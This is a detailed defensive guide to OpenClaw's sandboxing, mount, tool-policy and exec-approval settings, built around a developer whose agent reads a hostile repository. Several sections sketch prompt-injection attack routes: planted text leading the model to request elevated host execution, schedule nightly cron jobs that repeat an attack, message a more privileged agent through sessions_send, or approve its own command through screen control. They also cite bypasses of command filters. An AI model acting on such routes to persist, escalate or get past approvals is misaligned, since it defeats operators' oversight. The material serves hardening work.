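`workspaceAccess` and bind mounts don't affect each other, so an operator who sets the workspace to `ro` may still have a writable mount from months ago. Mounting directories outside the workspace also requires a setting whose name begins with `dangerously`. That setting doesn't lift OpenClaw's ban on mounting the most sensitive locations. The July 2026 list of banned locations doesn't include `~/.openclaw`, which contains the transcripts and chat logins, so the operator should avoid mounting that directory or any folder inside it that holds secrets. Flaws in mount-path checks have also broken sandboxes before.

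Mounts are set for an agent or for the whole gateway, not per session. If the developer mounts the billing project so that her own chat can run the tests, the group chat with the same agent gets it too, whatever the scope setting. Existing containers keep their old mounts until `openclaw sandbox recreate` replaces them.

For code in a Git repository, OpenClaw can narrow a sandboxed session's access by giving it a managed worktree, a private checkout of one commit. The checkout leaves out the host's Git configuration, credential helpers, other branches and ignored files, where developers usually keep passwords for local use. The agent edits the private copy, and OpenClaw transfers the accepted changes to a worktree on the host. If the two have diverged, OpenClaw keeps both versions until somebody resolves the conflict. A managed worktree fits the public repository task much better than a writable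 mount of the developer's projects folder, because commands never get direct access to the original directory. The changed code still needs review before she runs it on the host.

### What remains when a conversation ends

By default, OpenClaw continues a session until someone types `/new` or `/reset`, though the operator can configure a reset daily or after a period of inactivity. A reset starts a new history but probably doesn't affect the container, because the January code identifies the container by the session's key, which stays the same after a reset. Files planted before the reset would then still be there afterwards.

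OpenClaw removes containers on their own schedule, by default after 24 hours without use or when they are seven days old. A container that stops but isn't removed loses its running processes and temporary files but keeps its workspace and anything written to its own file system. That file system is read-only by default, so the workspace is the main place where something harmful could last.

Removing a Docker container doesn't in itself delete the private workspace, which is a mounted host directory. An operator who wants its contents gone should check `~/.openclaw/sandboxes`, and one who needs them should copy them out before any clean-up. After an upgrade that changes how OpenClaw names containers, it creates new ones instead of reusing the old ones, which remain until they expire or the operator removes them. With the SSH backend, which runs commands on another machine, `recreate` deletes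 the remote workspace and refills it from the local one, so work that exists only on the remote machine is lost.

Sharing also makes it harder to end a guest's access. When an operator withdraws the invitation, OpenClaw cancels the background commands it has registered for that guest, and it can stop a container that only that guest has used. It leaves a deliberately shared container running because other people may need it, and a process that the guest's commands detached there may keep running too.

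Transcripts last longer than containers. OpenClaw now stores them on the host, in a separate database for each agent, and archives eligible sessions after 30 days without deleting their contents. Editing or deleting a chat message doesn't change the transcript. The developer can start an incognito thread from OpenClaw's browser interface. The thread's history stays in memory for at most 24 hours, but files the agent writes during the thread remain.

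Docker says its own sandbox product similarly keeps a workspace when a sandbox stops and restarts, and deletes it only when the sandbox is removed. Sandboxes for supported agents share a store of skills, which is read-only by default. If an operator gives one sandbox write access to that store, that sandbox can change the instructions that other sandboxes load.

### What stays outside the container

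Even with mode `all`, a good deal of OpenClaw runs on the host:

- The gateway, with the transcripts, the chat logins and the credentials for the model. Its plugins run there too.
- Tools that do their work in the gateway, such as those that read other sessions. The image, video and music tools also save their results outside the sandbox and then copy them in.
- Commands that use elevated mode, and commands that the gateway sends to a paired device such as the developer's Mac.
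- Parts of the Codex integration. In the June 2026 design, Codex's native code mode, the user's MCP servers and its app-backed plugins run in a process on the gateway's host. OpenClaw disables them while a sandbox is active. By July, an operator could opt into an experimental way of running them with a sandbox.

The optional sandboxed browser runs in a separate container from commands. It needs networking because the gateway has to connect to it. In the January code, both containers mount the same workspace, so if the operator enables the browser and gives it internet access, a file written by an offline command could be uploaded through a web page. OpenClaw turns the browser off by default and denies the browser tool to sandboxed sessions.

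Some operators run the gateway itself in a container. This makes installation tidier but gives little protection against a malicious plugin, because the gateway still needs the host's Docker socket to start sandboxes.

### The developer's conversations compared

Suppose the developer now sandboxes every session, separates direct messages by sender and mounts the billing project for all her agents:

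```json5
{
  session: { dmScope: "per-channel-peer" },
  agents: {
    defaults: {
      sandbox: {
        mode: "all",
        scope: "session",
        workspaceAccess: "none",
        docker: {
          binds: ["/home/dev/billing:/billing:rw"],
          dangerouslyAllowExternalBindSources: true,
        },
      },
    },
  },
}
```

With `per-channel-peer`, her own WhatsApp messages have a separate history instead of joining the main session. The billing tests and the public repository task still share that history, because she requests both from the same chat. The table shows what an attacker who had taken over each conversation could reach under each scope. It assumes that the stranger has gained permission to write to the agent and that the session tools can't see other conversations.

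| Conversation | History it can read | Files it can read and change: `session` | Files: `agent` | Files: `shared` | What remains afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Her WhatsApp chat, with the billing tests and the repository task | All her earlier messages in that chat | The billing project and this chat's workspace | The billing project and one workspace for all three conversations | The same, plus the sandbox files of her other agents | Transcript, changes to the billing project, workspace files |
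| The group chat | The group's messages | The billing project and the group's workspace | As above | As above | The same, including copies of the group's attachments |
| The stranger's direct messages | Only the stranger's own | The billing project and the stranger's workspace | As above | As above | The same, including anything planted for a later command |

The billing project appears in every cell because the mount applies across all sessions. In this configuration, even `session` wouldn't stop the stranger from deleting it. The scope determines which other commands can encounter a file planted in the workspace: later commands in the same chat under `session`, commands from any of the agent's chats under `agent`, and commands from all agents under `shared`.

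If she switched the mode to `off`, each session could open everything that her user account can, including the transcripts of the other conversations. The sessions would still have separate histories, but a shell command could read the database that holds them.

The developer can remove the billing project from the group's and the stranger's rows by creating a second agent for other people and mounting the project only for her own. The second agent has its own workspace, transcripts and mounts. In a similar example from OpenClaw, the private agent runs without a sandbox, while the public one always runs in a sandbox and may only read files. The developer's private agent should also stay in a sandbox, because the hostile repository reaches her through it. Both agents would still depend on the same gateway and share its trust boundary.

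## How are lists of allowed and forbidden tools designed?

The developer has to decide which tools, as well as which folders, to give her second agent, the one for her colleagues. A container restricts what a shell command can reach, but the tools that schedule jobs or write to other chats work through the gateway, outside any container, so the tool policy is the main control on them. OpenClaw applies this policy before sending a request to the model. The model therefore doesn't receive the description of a forbidden tool, and no wording in a message can make the tool available again.

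An operator can write the policy as an allowlist, which permits only the tools it names, or as a denylist, which forbids only the tools it names. Both can give the same result if the operator has considered every tool, but an agent can use an unlisted tool only under a denylist.

Unlisted tools are common because OpenClaw keeps adding new ones. In OpenClaw release 2026.6.9, from June, the group of tools for paired devices contained only `nodes`. By October, OpenClaw had added `computer` to that group, `terminal` to the user-interface tools and `conversations_send` to the session tools. A denylist that named every dangerous tool in June would have had no entry for these three.

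Some products ask a person about unlisted cases. Docker's *Permissions* describes an agent runtime that checks its deny rules, then its allow rules, and applies the session's safety mode to everything else. Claude Code works similarly. Teaching slides from UT Austin show a configuration that runs `git status` without a prompt, asks before `git push`, and uses a default mode for the rest. Asking suits a developer at a terminal better than one who has sent a WhatsApp message and put her phone away.

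### Fail-safe defaults and the case for denylists

In 1975, the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder published eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", an idea they credit to E. Glaser in 1965. Designers of a large system will inevitably give some parts too little thought, so it is safer to deny access by default and allow it only when there is a reason to.

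Saltzer and Schroeder also considered how people discover mistakes. If the developer forgets to put `read` on an allowlist, she notices within minutes because her agent can't open a file. But when `cron`, the scheduling tool, is missing from a denylist, everything works normally, and she may learn of the mistake only when an attacker exploits it.

OpenClaw's documentation page *Tool and agent permissions* gives a configuration for a public agent that denies a tool called `image`. The image inspection tool is now called `view_image`, so that entry no longer matches it. The mistake is harmless only because the configuration also has an allowlist that omits `view_image`. The command `openclaw doctor --fix` updates the old name in existing configurations.

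The case for denylists is mostly practical. A coding agent's work is hard to predict, so an operator with a tight allowlist has to keep extending it, and some operators will lose patience and allow everything. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, psychological acceptability, addresses this danger by requiring protection that people find easy enough to apply routinely and correctly. Docker's *Policies* similarly notes that if network rules allow everything except named hosts, agents can install packages and call outside services "without additional configuration".

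A denylist is a defensible choice for a private agent that only the developer can message, though hostile text can still reach the agent, as in the repository task. An agent that reads messages from strangers does a narrower job, so an allowlist is easier to write and more useful. The two also work well together. The allowlist defines the job, and a few denials keep certain tools blocked even if someone carelessly adds them to the allowlist later.

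### OpenClaw's layers and groups

OpenClaw combines lists from several places:

| Layer | Setting | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Profile | `tools.profile` | A ready-made allowlist for a type of work |
| Provider | `tools.byProvider` | Different limits for particular model companies or models |
| Global | `tools.allow`, `tools.deny` | Limits for every agent on the gateway |
| Per-agent | `agents.entries.<id>.tools` | Limits for one agent |
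| Sandbox | `tools.sandbox.tools` | Limits that apply only to sandboxed sessions |

OpenClaw's *Multi-agent sandbox and tools* divides the lists of allowed and forbidden tools into seven steps and adds an eighth for subagents, the helper sessions that an agent starts. An operator who sometimes uses a cheaper model that is easier to manipulate can use the provider layer to give that model fewer tools.

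OpenClaw has four tool profiles. `minimal` contains little more than a status tool, `messaging` has tools for conversations, and `coding` adds files, shell commands, web access and scheduling. `full` applies no filter to the built-in tools, which is also what happens when no profile is set. By September 2026, OpenClaw had made `coding` the setup default for new local installations, so `exec`, which runs shell commands, is normally available from the start.

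Operators can use a group name instead of listing each tool. `group:fs` stands for `read`, `write`, `edit` and `apply_patch`, and `group:runtime` includes exec and the tool that manages running processes. Denying a group also covers tools added to it later. For example, a rule written in June against `group:nodes` covers the new `computer` tool, while a rule against `nodes` alone doesn't. However, this can also block tools the operator didn't mean to deny. The PDF tool now belongs to two groups, and an existing denial of either one removes it.

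When layers combine, a denial in any layer overrides permission in the others. Once an allowlist has an entry, it blocks every tool not on it. Anthropic's Claude Code also enforces explicit deny rules when the sandbox's auto-allow mode has turned off most permission prompts.

### The policy as a formula

Let P be the tools in the profile, E any extras the operator has added to it, A₁, A₂ and so on the allowlists in the other layers, and D₁, D₂ and so on all the denylists. The agent's tools are then:

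```text
T = ((P ∪ E) ∩ A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ …) − (D₁ ∪ D₂ ∪ …)
```

T contains the tools that appear in every allowlist and in no denylist. A layer without an allowlist counts as permitting every tool. The order of the layers does not affect T, because intersections and unions do not depend on order. It affects only which rule is logged as the reason for removing a tool.

The extras in E come from a setting called `alsoAllow`, which adds tools to a profile without replacing it. It is the only list that widens access, and a denial elsewhere still overrides it. OpenClaw rejects a configuration that sets both `allow` and `alsoAllow` in the same scope, because `allow` narrows access instead of widening it.

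Suppose the developer writes this policy for the agent her colleagues use:

```json5
{
  tools: {
    profile: "coding",
    alsoAllow: ["browser"],
    deny: ["gateway", "cron", "sessions_spawn", "sessions_send"],
  },
  agents: {
    entries: {
      team: {
        sandbox: { mode: "all" },
        tools: { deny: ["write", "edit", "apply_patch"] },
      },
    },
  },
}
```

She hasn't changed the sandbox layer, so its default lists apply. The table shows how the policy applies to ten tools. `docs__read_docs` comes from an MCP server.

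| Tool | Profile plus extras | Global denylist | Agent denylist | Sandbox defaults | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `read` | Yes | – | – | Allowed | Available |
| `exec` | Yes | – | – | Allowed | Available |
| `write` | Yes | – | Denied | Allowed | Blocked |
| `edit` | Yes | – | Denied | Allowed | Blocked |
| `sessions_send` | Yes | Denied | – | Allowed | Blocked |
| `cron` | Yes | Denied | – | Denied | Blocked |
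| `browser` | Yes, as an extra | – | – | Denied | Blocked |
| `web_fetch` | Yes | – | – | Not listed | Blocked |
| `docs__read_docs` | Yes | – | – | Not listed | Blocked |
| `message` | No | – | – | Not listed | Blocked |

Only `read` and `exec` remain. The browser she added is unavailable to this agent because the sandbox layer denies it. She also might not have expected to lose access to web pages and the documentation server, which she never forbade.

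One example in OpenClaw's documentation appears to be wrong under this formula. It gives a support agent the `messaging` profile and `allow: ["slack"]`, and describes the result as messaging tools plus Slack. But under OpenClaw's rules, that allowlist blocks everything except `slack`, and the profile doesn't contain `slack`, so the agent may have no tools at all. Using `alsoAllow` instead would add Slack to the profile's tools, which seems to be the intended result.

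### The default lists for sandboxed sessions

The sandbox defaults in the table come from a configuration listing that OpenClaw had published by September 2026. They allow exec, process management, the four file tools and five session tools, including the ones that start and message sessions. They deny `browser`, `canvas`, `nodes`, `cron`, `discord` and `gateway`.

Some of this listing's container settings can't be real defaults, but OpenClaw's later documentation supports most of its tool allowlist, at least indirectly. One example in the documentation uses `alsoAllow` to give sandboxed sessions web search, page fetching, memory search and MCP tools, which would be unnecessary if the defaults already allowed them. The default for the `message` tool is less certain, because another example describes a sandboxed family agent that can send messages, although the listing doesn't allow `message`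 and the example adds no tools at the sandbox layer. Either the default has changed or one of the pages is wrong. `openclaw sandbox explain` prints the lists in force and shows whether they come from the agent, the global settings or the defaults.

### Why some tools are too powerful for untrusted text

OpenClaw recommends denying `gateway`, `cron`, `sessions_spawn` and `sessions_send` for any agent that handles untrusted content. The sandbox defaults also deny the browser and device tools. All of these tools can have effects that outlast the conversation or extend beyond the agent's own workspace.

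The `gateway` tool can update or restart OpenClaw and read its configuration, which can reveal secrets and the layout of the host. In May 2026, the tool could still make lasting changes to a narrow set of configuration options, but by October it could no longer write configuration. The restricted profiles also leave out its ability to read configuration. Only the owner can use the tool, which stops a stranger, but in the repository task the hostile text arrives during the owner's own request.

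The ability to change settings has moved to a tool called `openclaw`, which the recommended denylist doesn't name. The tool checks who is asking, and a session with restricted permissions needs human approval for each change, but under the default Full Access permission it makes permitted changes without asking for approval. The `minimal`, `coding` and `messaging` profiles exclude it. If an operator uses no profile and denies only the four recommended tools, `openclaw` may still be available, because a denylist blocks only the tools it names.

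`cron` creates jobs that keep running after the chat ends. An attacker who controls the model for one minute could schedule a job that repeats the attack every night, each time in a fresh session with no trace of the original conversation. Some jobs run a command directly, so denying `exec` while allowing `cron` may still leave a way to run commands, unless the operator also sets `allowCommandJobs: false` in the stricter policy that OpenClaw offers for managed deployments.

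An agent can use `sessions_spawn` to delegate work to a new session, which may run under another agent with more tools. The operator can restrict which agents the calling agent may choose. The calling agent can also set `sandbox: "require"`, which makes the request fail if the new session would run outside a sandbox. But that option is part of the tool call, so a manipulated model can leave it out.

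`sessions_send` puts text into an existing session. If the group agent can't run commands but the developer's private agent can, an attacker in the group might get the private agent to run them. By default, an unsandboxed agent can reach every session on the gateway, including those of other agents. OpenClaw limits a sandboxed agent to the sessions it started itself, which probably explains why the sandbox defaults permit the tool. OpenClaw's example of a public agent also permits both session tools and limits their reach with a visibility setting, although the same page advises denying them.

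The browser tool can act on any website where its browser is logged in, so an attacker may be able to use the operator's email or cloud accounts without stealing a password. The tool also adds untrusted text to the model's input. OpenClaw's May guide recommended treating remote browser control like operator access and keeping personal accounts out of a browser that a shared agent uses.

Device tools let the agent act on other machines. If the developer has paired her Mac with the gateway, the `nodes` tool can run commands on the Mac, outside the host's container. Pairing identifies the Mac but doesn't approve individual commands, and by default the Mac runs them without an approval prompt. A separate denylist for device commands matches only the exact name of a command type, such as `system.run`, not the shell text inside it.

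For similar reasons, OpenClaw's *fix* for gaps in its web interface blocks `gateway`, both session tools and the WhatsApp login tool by default when another program calls OpenClaw's tools over HTTP.

### The policy filters names, not effects

The developer's policy left her colleagues' agent with `read` and `exec`, but no dedicated tool for changing files. The agent can still use `exec` to run shell commands such as `echo "done" > notes.txt`, which creates or overwrites a file wherever the container permits writing. OpenClaw's *Policy as code* acknowledges that denying `write` while allowing `exec` doesn't make shell commands read-only, and leaves the sandbox to limit side effects.

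OpenClaw's documentation once encouraged this mistake. A copy from April 2026 labeled almost the same combination, with exec allowed and the file-changing tools denied, a "Safe Execution Agent (no file modifications)". The current heading, "Shell execution with filesystem tools disabled", is accurate.

The same problem affects most other denials if the agent keeps exec:

| Denied tool | What a shell command may still do | What limits the effect |
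| --- | --- | --- |
| `write`, `edit`, `apply_patch` | Change files | Read-only mounts |
| `read` | Print a file's contents | Leaving the file out of the container |
| `web_fetch` | Download a page | A container without a network |
| `cron` | Use the operating system's own scheduler | A container, which keeps the command away from the host's scheduler |
| `gateway` | Read or edit OpenClaw's configuration file | A container that doesn't include `~/.openclaw` |

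The `gateway` row matters most. On an unsandboxed host, a command could edit that file and remove the denylist. Fine-grained tool rules therefore do little to restrict an agent that has exec on the host.

Denying exec is much more effective. No chat command can restore it, and elevated mode changes where exec runs but doesn't grant it. To make an agent read-only through the tool policy, the operator has to deny `group:runtime` as well as the file-changing tools. OpenClaw's read-only permission mode similarly leaves out `write`, `edit` and `apply_patch` and makes exec refuse every call. If the agent needs exec to run tests, the operator has to block file changes with a read-only mount instead.

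Rules can also allow or block each shell command based on its text. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests of commercial agents. In one, the researchers got past this kind of command filter because programs it allowed could start other programs.

Allowing `write` also enables `apply_patch` on compatible models, but denying `write` doesn't deny `apply_patch`. To block file changes, an operator therefore has to deny each file-changing tool separately or deny `group:fs`, which also removes `read`.

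You can't tell from a tool's name how much it can do. The family agent in OpenClaw's example is allowed only `read` and `message`, but `message` isn't limited to the current chat by default, so the example adds two settings that confine it. These settings apply to sending, editing and deleting messages, while separate permissions control reading them.

### Plugin and MCP tools

An operator can't know every tool in advance if some come from an MCP server, because the server supplies its own list, which can change when somebody updates it. OpenClaw groups these tools under a plugin called `bundle-mcp`, which the `coding` and `messaging` profiles allow automatically. An operator who chose `coding` for its known tools therefore also allows every tool that her configured MCP servers offer.

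In a sandboxed session, MCP tools must also pass the sandbox's allowlist, which doesn't include them by default. Unless the operator adds them, the server starts normally but its tools never reach the model. The operator can allow all MCP tools with `bundle-mcp`, all plugin tools with `group:plugins`, or one server's tools with a pattern such as `outlook__*`. The pattern is usually the best choice because it doesn't allow tools from servers installed later.

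These patterns use a cleaned-up version of the server's name. Tool names from a server configured as "Outlook Graph" begin with `outlook-graph__`, and OpenClaw may shorten long names and number duplicates. A wrong name in a denylist leaves the tool available with no sign of trouble, whereas somebody will notice a tool that is missing because of a wrong name in an allowlist.

Deny patterns that describe actions are weaker still. One OpenClaw example allows `docs__read_docs` and denies `docs__delete_*`. The denial alone wouldn't block a tool named `docs__purge`, but the allowlist does because the tool isn't on it.

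If OpenClaw needs a server's list of tools to apply a restrictive policy and can't retrieve the list, it leaves out the whole server. This is an example of failing closed, which means refusing an action when a check can't be completed.

### Misconfiguration

Most layers can only narrow access, which makes it tempting to assume that a strict global setting limits every agent. Some settings replace a global value instead:

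- An agent's own profile overrides the global one. If the developer sets `minimal` for the whole gateway and later gives the group agent `coding` so that it can run tests, that agent gets exec. A global denylist would have held. `openclaw security audit` warns about an overridden `minimal` profile.
- An agent's own sandbox lists replace the global sandbox lists. Suppose she denies `sessions_send` in the global sandbox layer, then writes a separate sandbox list for one agent to admit an MCP server. Her denial no longer applies to that agent unless she repeats it.
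- OpenClaw can also vary tools by sender, with a setting called `toolsBySender`. An agent's entry for a sender overrides the global entry, even if the agent's entry is empty. An empty entry that looks like a placeholder can therefore cancel a restriction.

Sender rules are also limited because they check only who made the current request, not who wrote the rest of the model's input. If the developer denies exec to everyone in the group except herself, her request may still reach the model alongside a log that a colleague pasted in earlier, and the model reads that log with her tools available.

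Two pages of OpenClaw's documentation from autumn 2026 list different members for `group:automation`. One includes the `openclaw` tool, which changes settings, and the other lists only `cron` and `gateway`. An operator who relies on that group to block configuration changes should check which tools it blocks in her own version.

In early 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Tools*, OpenClaw ignored an allowlist that named only unknown plugin tools, so the agent kept its built-in tools. A spelling mistake or a plugin that failed to load could therefore leave an agent with more tools than intended. Now, if an explicit allowlist leaves no usable tools, OpenClaw stops before it contacts the model.

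For managed deployments, OpenClaw also offers a final allowlist called `gatewayPolicy`, which follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle more strictly. It accepts only individual tool names, without groups or wildcards, and requires a separate list of permitted actions for tools that have several. For example, it can let a model look at scheduled jobs without letting it create any. OpenClaw checks the policy again just before execution, after any extensions have had a chance to alter the request. However, somebody has to add every new tool by hand and restart the gateway, and the policy doesn't cover Codex's native tools.

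Automatic checks can catch some of the remaining errors. Apache Magpie, an open source project, compares its coding agent's live permission settings with an approved baseline and fails the build if they differ. It also requires certain denials to be present word for word, so nobody can drop one by accident while editing the baseline. An OpenClaw operator can run a simpler check by sending each agent a request that needs a forbidden tool, then reading the log to see which rule removed the tool.

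## Can a shell command be approved or refused by its text?

A tool policy either gives an agent the exec tool or withholds it. An operator who wants the agent to run the billing tests but not delete the project needs a finer rule. That rule could check the command's text, which the gateway has in full before anything runs. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes such a check for commands that run on a real host, either the gateway's own or a paired device. Depending on the settings, a rule, a person or an automatic reviewer decides whether the command may run.

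### Why the text is a poor guide to the effect

The command `python3 report.py` names an interpreter, which is a program that runs code, and a file. What it does depends on the file's contents. `npm test` is even less informative, because it runs whatever the project's `package.json` lists under "test", and the agent can usually edit that file. Sometimes the code is in the command itself, as in `python3 -c "print(2 + 2)"`, but checking it would require analyzing Python.

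The shell also rewrites a command before running it. `wc -l *` counts the lines in whatever files the directory contains at that moment, and `wc -l $REPORT` depends on the current value of a variable. A filter that reads the text before this expansion checks a different command from the one that runs. GitLab's *CVE-2026-28463* (2026) describes an OpenClaw flaw of this kind, which let simple text-processing commands read local files without approval.

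Many ordinary programs start other programs. `timeout 60 npm test` begins with `timeout` but runs npm, `find` can run a command on every file it finds, and `git commit` runs any hook scripts installed in the repository.

The same command can also do different things at different times. A script's contents may change after somebody approves it. A program's name can refer to a different program if another with the same name appears earlier on the PATH, the list of directories that the shell searches.

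Denylists of commands have a further weakness. Each of these commands leaves the project without the text of `notes.txt`:

```bash
rm notes.txt
mv notes.txt /tmp/
cp /dev/null notes.txt
python3 -c "import os; os.remove('notes.txt')"
```

A rule against `rm` stops only the first of these four commands. With an allowlist, the operator doesn't have to think of the other three. OpenClaw's approvals are built around an allowlist.

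### How OpenClaw checks a command

OpenClaw's *Permission modes* lists five modes for commands on the host:

| Mode | Command on the allowlist | Any other command |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `deny` | Refused | Refused |
| `allowlist` | Runs | Refused without a prompt |
| `ask` | Runs | A person decides |
| `auto` | Runs | An automatic reviewer allows it, refuses it or asks a person |
| `full` | Runs | Runs |

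In autumn 2026 the default was `full`, so an operator who wants these checks has to turn them on. The host also has approval settings separate from the main configuration, and the stricter of the two normally applies.

An allowlist entry names a program by its path or bare name. OpenClaw also lets six text filters (`cut`, `uniq`, `head`, `tail`, `tr` and `wc`) run without an entry, as long as they only process text that another command passes to them. According to the advanced part of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, OpenClaw enforces this by rejecting file names as arguments and passing the remaining arguments as literal text, so `*` and `$HOME` lose their special meaning. It never gives `awk`, `sed` or `jq` this exemption, because checking their arguments could not guarantee that they read only the incoming text.

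Suppose the developer runs her gateway on Linux in `allowlist` mode, and her only entry is `rg`, a program that searches files:

| Command | Result | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `rg TODO src` | Runs | `rg` is on the list |
| `rg TODO src \| wc -l` | Runs | `wc` only counts the text it receives |
| `wc -l notes.txt` | Refused | `wc` would open a file |
| `rg TODO src && npm test` | Refused | Every part of a chain must pass, and `npm` isn't on the list |
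| `rg TODO src > todo.txt` | Refused | This mode doesn't support redirecting output to a file |
| `rg "$(cat word.txt)" src` | Refused | The shell would run a second command inside the first |
| `LANG=C rg TODO src` | Refused | The command changes an environment variable |
| `./rg TODO src` | Refused | A bare name matches only a program that the shell finds through the PATH |

Several of these refusals block harmless commands, because the filter rejects what it can't analyse. The list also permits more than it appears to. An entry that names only a program permits all of its options, and `rg` has an option that runs another program on each file before searching it. The operator can add a pattern that restricts the arguments, but a second entry for the same program without a pattern cancels the restriction.

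OpenClaw's `strictInlineEval` setting, which is off by default, requires approval for inline code commands such as `python3 -c` and `node -e`, even when the interpreter is on the allowlist. The approver can't make the permission permanent. Some sessions with full permissions skip the check even when the setting is on. OpenClaw's assurance that no fallback setting can weaken this requirement therefore applies only to sessions that run the check.

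### Approvals tied to one exact command

Suppose the developer switches to `ask`, and the agent tries to run `./cleanup.sh` on the host. She reads the prompt on her phone 20 minutes later. By then, OpenClaw has recorded the exact arguments, the working directory, the environment, the program that will run and the contents of the script. It checks them again just before launch. If somebody has edited `cleanup.sh` since the prompt, or if the same name now leads to a different program, OpenClaw refuses to run the command.

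This solves much of the problem of changes after review, but it covers only one script file. If `cleanup.sh` loads a second script, that script can still change unnoticed. OpenClaw calls the file check "best-effort". The protection is also weaker on paired devices. When a shell command starts other programs there, OpenClaw does not record their identity until the approved command arrives, so it would miss a program swapped during the wait.

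When OpenClaw can't identify exactly one file behind an interpreter command, it refuses to run the command on the strength of an approval. OpenClaw gives package scripts as an example, and `npm test` runs a package script. The developer's most routine request is therefore one that she can't approve case by case. She can run the tests in a sandbox, or she can write an allowlist entry by hand:

```json
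{ "pattern": "npm", "argPattern": "^test$" }
```

The entry permits `npm test` and doesn't permit `npm install`. It expresses her wishes exactly, but `package.json` still determines what the command does.

An approver who chooses "Always allow" creates a narrower entry, which covers the same arguments in the same directory. Entries saved this way before release 2026.8.1 applied in any directory. OpenClaw deactivates them after an upgrade, so the operator has to approve those commands again.

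### Who can approve, and what happens when nobody does

The developer can answer an approval prompt in OpenClaw's browser interface, in its apps or by sending `/approve` in the chat where the request began. On Discord and Telegram, OpenClaw checks whether she is on a list of approvers. On Slack, Matrix and Microsoft Teams, it uses the conversation's ordinary access rules, so a colleague who is allowed to instruct the agent in a group can presumably also approve the resulting commands. OpenClaw advises operators to treat permission to approve commands as equivalent to permission to run commands remotely.

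A pending request expires after 30 minutes by default. If it expires or no approver is reachable, the `askFallback` setting determines the outcome. The default is now `deny`, which refuses the command. The operator can instead apply the allowlist or choose `full`, which adds no restriction beyond the existing policy. In release 2026.5.7, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* still listed `full` as the default. Prompts were also off by default, so the fallback was seldom used, but an operator who turned prompts on at that time should check which value her host has saved.

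Scheduled jobs need separate treatment because they often run at night. OpenClaw sends their approval requests only to connected apps, never to a chat, where the same question would come up at every run. If no app is connected, it refuses the command immediately. "Always allow" on a scheduled job covers one command in that job and stops working if the command, its directory or its environment differs by a single byte. Otherwise, it lasts until somebody revokes it or until it reaches an expiry set by the operator, if there is one.

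### Claude Code's rules

When none of Claude Code's allow, ask and deny rules covers an action, the permission mode determines what happens. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user. In `bypassPermissions` mode, it approves nearly everything, which makes allow rules pointless, but Anthropic's *Permission modes* states that deny rules still block actions. OpenClaw's allowlist has no equivalent of an ask rule, such as the one for `git push` in the UT Austin slides.

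As of November 2025, according to Anthropic's *SDK Permissions*, hooks ran before any rule. A hook could therefore stop a command that the mode would have approved. According to the same documentation, the `acceptEdits` mode automatically approved shell commands such as `mv` and `rm` as well as file edits, so its name can mislead users who don't expect it to allow deletions.

Deny rules for shell commands have the weakness shown earlier with `notes.txt`. A rule against pushing to the main branch makes clear that the agent should not do so and will block the usual command, but a script with a different name can still push to that branch.

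OpenClaw can also use Claude Code as the program that runs the agent. According to the May 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, OpenClaw started Claude Code in `bypassPermissions` mode when OpenClaw's policy was to run everything without prompts. By autumn, it started Claude Code in the default mode and applied its own policy through hooks. When prompts are on for unlisted commands, OpenClaw also checks Claude Code's shell commands against its allowlist. Claude Code still runs those commands outside OpenClaw's sandbox.

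### Human attention and automatic review

A person approving a command sees the same text that a filter does, and can't tell what `cleanup.sh` does without opening it. But the person also knows what the task is. If a developer asked for a spelling correction and the agent wants to contact an unfamiliar server, she can tell something is wrong without understanding every option in the command.

Approval prompts only work while the operator is still reading them. Anthropic cited approval fatigue, the habit of approving prompts without reading them, as one of its arguments for the sandbox that cut its own prompts by 84%. An operator can check her records for this habit by counting how often she refuses and measuring how quickly she approves. If she approves everything within two seconds, her review provides very little protection.

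OpenClaw's Mac app guards against some kinds of careless or false approval. The Return key alone doesn't approve a command, and the approval panel shows invisible characters as visible codes, so a command can't hide part of its text that way. While a request is pending, the app also blocks mouse and keyboard input that the agent sends through the app's computer control, because an agent that can operate the screen might otherwise approve its own command. OpenClaw warns that other automation tools on the same Mac can bypass this block.

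Permanent approvals reduce the number of prompts. So does the `auto` mode, which OpenClaw recommends for coding agents that need host access. In this mode, a reviewer can permit a single command of low or medium risk. If it refuses, it gives the agent a reason so the agent can try something safer. A person has to decide after three refusals in a row on the gateway, or when the review fails. Some commands always go to a person, including those wrapped in a login shell, because the shell's startup files could change what the command does.

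The automated reviewer has an advantage over a developer at the end of a long day because it doesn't get bored. But it also judges mostly from text. If it is a language model, as its written reasons suggest, an attacker can try to mislead it as he misled the agent. OpenClaw gives no error rate for the reviewer, so operators can't yet calculate how much risk they accept in return for fewer interruptions.

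Other products take the same approach. The unofficial Claude Code Playbook's *Permission Modes* describes an `auto` mode in Claude Code in which a classifier approves or blocks actions, and recommends it for long sessions. Codex also has an automatic reviewer. When an operator selects `auto` for Codex sessions in OpenClaw, OpenClaw typically pairs that reviewer with a sandbox that allows writes only in the workspace, and overrides looser settings. This seems better than using the reviewer alone, because a wrongly approved command does less damage inside the sandbox.

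### Elevated mode and the roles it cannot override

Some commands have to run on the host. The developer's agent may not be able to access the credentials that her deployment script needs from inside a container. She can send `/elevated on run the deployment script`, and the exec tool then runs outside the sandbox for that message. If she sends `/elevated on` by itself, the change applies to the whole session, and she may forget to reverse it.

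Elevated mode is available only if the operator has enabled it, for the gateway and optionally for each agent, and the sender is on an allowlist for the chat app in use. Approvals still apply under `/elevated on`. `/elevated full` skips them only if both the configuration and the host's settings already permit commands without prompts.

The sender check doesn't help much against prompt injection. According to OpenClaw, a tool call can request elevated execution, which runs the command outside the sandbox. In the repository task, the planted text might cause the model to make that request, and the check would pass because the sender is the developer, who is on the allowlist. If approvals are off, nothing else would stop the command. An agent that reads public repositories should therefore have elevated mode disabled.

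A stronger option for teams that share a gateway is to give some users a role that requires a sandbox. Elevated mode can't override that requirement. An administrator assigns roles to people with verified identities. In an example from OpenClaw's *Operator scopes*, maintainers may run commands on the host and approve requests, while guests who use the same agent always work in a sandbox.

OpenClaw records this requirement before a guest's session first runs, and nobody can remove it from that session later, even by promoting the guest. Helper sessions and scheduled jobs started from that session inherit the requirement. A guest also can't avoid it by joining a colleague's session that runs on the host, because OpenClaw refuses to start a run for her there, even if the colleague invited her.

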